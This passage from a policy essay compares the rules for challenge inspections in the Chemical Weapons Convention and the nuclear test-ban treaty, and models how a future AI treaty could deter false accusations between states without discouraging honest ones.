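Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. It must supply the information behind its concern and refrain from "unfounded" requests. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. At least 31 of the Council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The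 accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision, so if both have seats, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which is not in force, allows an inspection only if 30 council members vote for it. Abstaining therefore helps the accused, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty it helps the accuser. The council must decide within 96 hours of the request. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote.

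| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes that decide it | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Deadline for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Review after the inspection | Whether there was a violation, whether the request was within scope, and whether the accuser abused its right | Whether there was a violation, and whether the accuser abused its right |
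| Penalties named in the text | Some or all of the inspection's cost | The cost of preparations, a temporary ban on requesting inspections, and a temporary ban on serving on the council |

The three penalties in the test-ban treaty apply only if the council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason. If an inspection is completed and finds nothing, the council must still consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, but the treaty specifies no penalty for that case. It refers the council to its general enforcement rules, under which members can suspend a state's rights if it fails to correct a problem in time.

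Neither article defines "abusive", but the test-ban treaty requires a request to be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring network or technical information that a state has lawfully gathered with national technical means (its own monitoring tools, such as satellites). Informants' reports don't qualify. A similar rule in an AI treaty would exclude claims from a fabricator like Curveball, but also evidence from the engineer who copied Heron's log.

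The penalties in both treaties apply only to inspection requests, so an official who makes an accusation in a speech, as DiNanno did over Lop Nur, risks no penalty. Harsher penalties for requests could therefore encourage governments to make their accusations at press conferences instead, where they don't have to show evidence. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving the accusing state ten days after a public accusation to file a formal one, and publicly recording whether it did.

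### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when it took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In October 2025, the OPCW's director-general reminded members that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW (2025)), so a government has to ask for one.

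One possible reason governments do not request an inspection is fear that it will fail. Inspectors normally have no more than 84 hours at the site, and an accuser that names the wrong building may give a guilty rival a favourable report to quote for years. Delays would make failure more likely. By the end of May 2025, 51 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had not said where inspectors should enter their countries, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since governments seldom say publicly why they did not request an inspection.

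Political repercussions are another deterrent to requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *For the Sake of All Mankind* (Galvis, 2025), a Princeton thesis, argues that states have seen these inspections as too drastic, technically complicated and polarising. The repercussions may also have grown with time, because the convention's first request would now be a major diplomatic event. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to identify problems that such an inspection might face, according to the Office of Justice Programs. Some officials and analysts were already worried that the procedure would lose its credibility unless a state used it soon. Galvis thinks this has since happened to some extent, and that states which use small amounts of chemical weapons no longer expect a challenge inspection or severe punishment.

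Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of challenge inspections to protection by great powers. That explanation fits Syria, but its ally Russia has no veto in the OPCW's council and would have needed 31 votes to stop an inspection. In 2017 the council even voted down a Russian-Iranian proposal for an inspection in Syria, which Western diplomats suspected was meant to cause confusion, according to The Century Foundation. A protector can still threaten the accuser or help the suspect obstruct inspectors, so protection may have made a challenge inspection look pointless or dangerous even though it did not make one legally impossible.

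The best-supported explanation is that states had easier alternatives. The OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria began with an agreement between the organisation and the Syrian foreign ministry. A member can also ask the council to obtain a written explanation from another member. France and other states jointly made such a request in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

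Some governments bypass the organisation's procedures. In April 2025 the United States determined under its own law that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it later imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). The law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested an inspection after the Douma attack instead of bombing Syria.

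The alternatives often leave the main question open. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* reports that the OPCW, after a visit to Ukraine, did not decide whether anyone had used the tear gas CS as a chemical weapon and named no perpetrator. In November 2026 Britain was still calling for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. In the same speech, Britain asked Sudan to complete a national investigation, which would leave the accused government to investigate itself.

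Fear of a penalty for abuse probably does little to explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an abusive accuser risks only having to pay for the inspection, which a large state could easily afford. The lack of requests is therefore poor evidence that the abuse clause deters lies. Without any requests, the OPCW's council has also never had to decide what counts as abuse.

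### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose Country A is considering a claim about Heron that it knows to be false. Let *q* be the probability that other governments accept the claim, either because a test wrongly flags Heron or because they act before any test takes place. If they accept it, Country A gains *G*. If they reject it, Country A pays a penalty *P*. On average, lying is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*P*, so the penalty deters only if:

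*P* > *qG* / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.4 and *G* is 10, the penalty must exceed 4/0.6, or about 6.7. If a gain of 10 represents a three-month delay to Country B's programme, the penalty must hurt Country A about as much as a two-month delay to its own programme. The penalties named in the two treaties are all much smaller than that.

| Chance that others accept the lie | Penalty must exceed (when the gain is 10) |
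|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 6.7 |
| 60% | 15 |
| 80% | 40 |

A better test of the accused state's model can do more to deter false accusations than a harsher penalty. If the test lowers the chance that a false accusation is accepted from 40 to 10 per cent, the penalty needed to deter one falls by five-sixths.

The formula can understate the required penalty in two ways. First, it assumes that Country A gains nothing from a claim that others reject, although suspicion and delay can harm Country B while the investigation continues. If the accusation alone is worth 2 to Country A, whatever the outcome, the penalty must exceed (4 + 2)/0.6, or 10. Second, the formula assumes that Country A is penalized every time others reject its lie. If the treaty body can prove dishonesty in only a quarter of those cases, the original figure of 6.7 rises to about 27.

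### The cost to honest accusers

The obvious way to make punishment more certain is to penalise every accusation that inspectors fail to confirm. But this would also punish a great many honest states. Take an accuser that is sincere and right 80 per cent of the time, and an inspection that confirms 70 per cent of true crossings and never confirms a false one. The share of its accusations that inspectors confirm is:

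0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56%

The honest accuser would face the penalty in the other 44 per cent of cases. Of every hundred accusations, 20 would be mistaken and 24 would be true but unconfirmed by inspectors, so more than half the penalties would be for true accusations.

An honest government that expected this might keep quiet. Suppose the penalty is 6.7, just enough to deter the liar in the first example. The honest accuser fails to get 44 per cent of its claims confirmed, so it loses an average of about 2.9 per claim in penalties and will speak up only if a confirmed claim is worth more than about 5.3 to it. A state with weaker intelligence, which is right only 60 per cent of the time, would see 42 per cent of its claims confirmed and would need a confirmed claim to be worth more than 9. Smaller countries would probably stop making accusations first, leaving most of them to the few governments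 with the best satellites and spies.

An inspection that fails to confirm an accusation is also weak evidence that the accuser lied. In these examples, a lying state's claim goes unconfirmed 60 per cent of the time, and an honest state's claim 44 per cent of the time. If a third country initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Country A was lying, an unconfirmed claim should raise that to only about 25 per cent.

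A treaty should therefore punish an accuser only when there is proof that it knew its claim was false or deliberately misled the treaty body about the evidence. Dishonest accusers will often escape under this rule, and the penalty for those caught would have to be very large to deter lying. But a regime can make lies less useful by testing models better, while it has no substitute for a true warning that a government was afraid to give.

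### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Proving a claim false does not show what the accuser believed. The IAEA needed only a few weeks to expose the Niger documents as forgeries, but its finding did not show who had forged them or whether President Bush knew the claim was weak. Even later inquiries with access to American and British government files did not establish that the leaders knew Iraq had no banned weapons.

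A treaty body would probably see far less than those inquiries did. Country A could refuse to open its intelligence files by saying, perhaps truthfully, that it had to protect its sources. In the yellow rain case, the American investigators' doubts became public only through requests under a freedom of information law, which many countries don't have. Officials can also protect themselves by not asking questions, since a minister who never asks whether the analysts doubt an informant won't appear in a memo as having known of their doubts.

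Under both treaties, a council of governments judges whether a request was abusive, and those governments may be allies or rivals of the accuser. SIPRI describes the OPCW's policymaking bodies as highly polarised because of the conflicts in Syria and Ukraine. A council this divided could judge accusers by how powerful their allies are instead of by whether they lied. Independent judges would be a better choice, though states would still argue about who appointed them.

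The treaty could make bad faith somewhat easier to prove by naming particular acts that count as evidence of it. Examples are altering a document, withholding contrary evidence after signing a statement that there is none, and submitting a claim that the state's own intelligence agency has already withdrawn. Judges could establish these acts from records, without deciding what a president privately believed. They would still need to obtain the records, perhaps from a whistleblower or a later government, so the treaty should allow a case to be reopened years afterwards.

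### Other ways to make lying costly

Since bad faith is so hard to prove, a regime also needs measures that discourage lying without requiring proof of it. One is to make the accuser put its evidence on record before the inspection. Country A could deposit a hash of its complete file on Heron, including the records of failed runs, when it makes the accusation. In a dispute, a judge could check the file against the hash, so Country A could no longer invent evidence after learning what inspectors had found. But a dishonest government could still deposit forged evidence or leave the failed runs out of the file from the start. An honest government may refuse to open the file later because doing so would expose a source. A judge could disregard evidence that the accuser refuses to show, but should not treat the refusal as proof of a lie.

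A treaty could also require the accuser to accept an equal inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty gives all members the same duty to accept verification, but it does not require an accuser to open its own sites in return. An AI treaty could require Country A to submit its own best model to the same test, under the same rules, in the same month. A state hiding a violation would then have a strong reason not to make an accusation. The superpowers accepted reciprocal inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, though these were routine and did not depend on an accusation. For 13 years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount.

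However, requiring accusers to accept an equal inspection would burden some countries more than others. A country with no advanced AI would have nothing to reveal and could accuse others freely, perhaps on behalf of a larger ally that wanted to keep its own laboratories closed. A leading AI power might stay silent about a crossing it was sure of in order to protect its own secrets.

The accuser could also pay for the inspection, as both treaties already allow in cases of abuse. But a bill that would strain a small country's budget is trivial compared with what a large country might gain by stopping a rival's AI programme. An AI treaty could scale the charge to each member's regular contribution and collect it in advance as a deposit, which it would return unless judges found bad faith. An honest accuser would lose only the use of the money during the case. That could be a problem for a poor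 country, so the treaty body might lend it the deposit.

A deposit would also help with states that do not pay what they owe. As of October 2026 the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution to the OPCW for the year, according to an expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The organisation was short of a quarter of its annual budget and had used up its reserve. A state that withholds its ordinary dues may well ignore a fine, and a treaty body that relies on one member for a fifth of its income may hesitate to fine that member.

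The last measure is to publish how many of each accuser's claims inspectors confirmed, refuted or left unresolved. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its implementing body to send every member the inspectors' final report and the outcome of the Executive Council's review. As this record grows, other governments could use it to estimate how often a state accuses innocent states.

But a short record can be misleading. Even if inspectors confirm 56 per cent of an honest state's accusations in the long run, there is about a 41 per cent chance that they will confirm at most one of the first three. The chemical weapons regime has had no challenge inspections in almost three decades, so it would have no record to publish. States might also protect their scores by raising only the easiest cases and keeping quiet about a hidden military model. The published record should therefore list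 unresolved claims separately from refuted ones.

A powerful state may ignore any of these measures, or leave the treaty if a penalty becomes too painful. The penalties most likely to work against it are those other members can impose without its cooperation, such as keeping its deposit, removing it from the council or refusing to join its sanctions. Suspending its right to request inspections would also be easy to enforce, but a rival could then cheat with less risk during the suspension. If Country A lost that right for two years and learned of a real crossing in that time, it would need another member to request an inspection for it.
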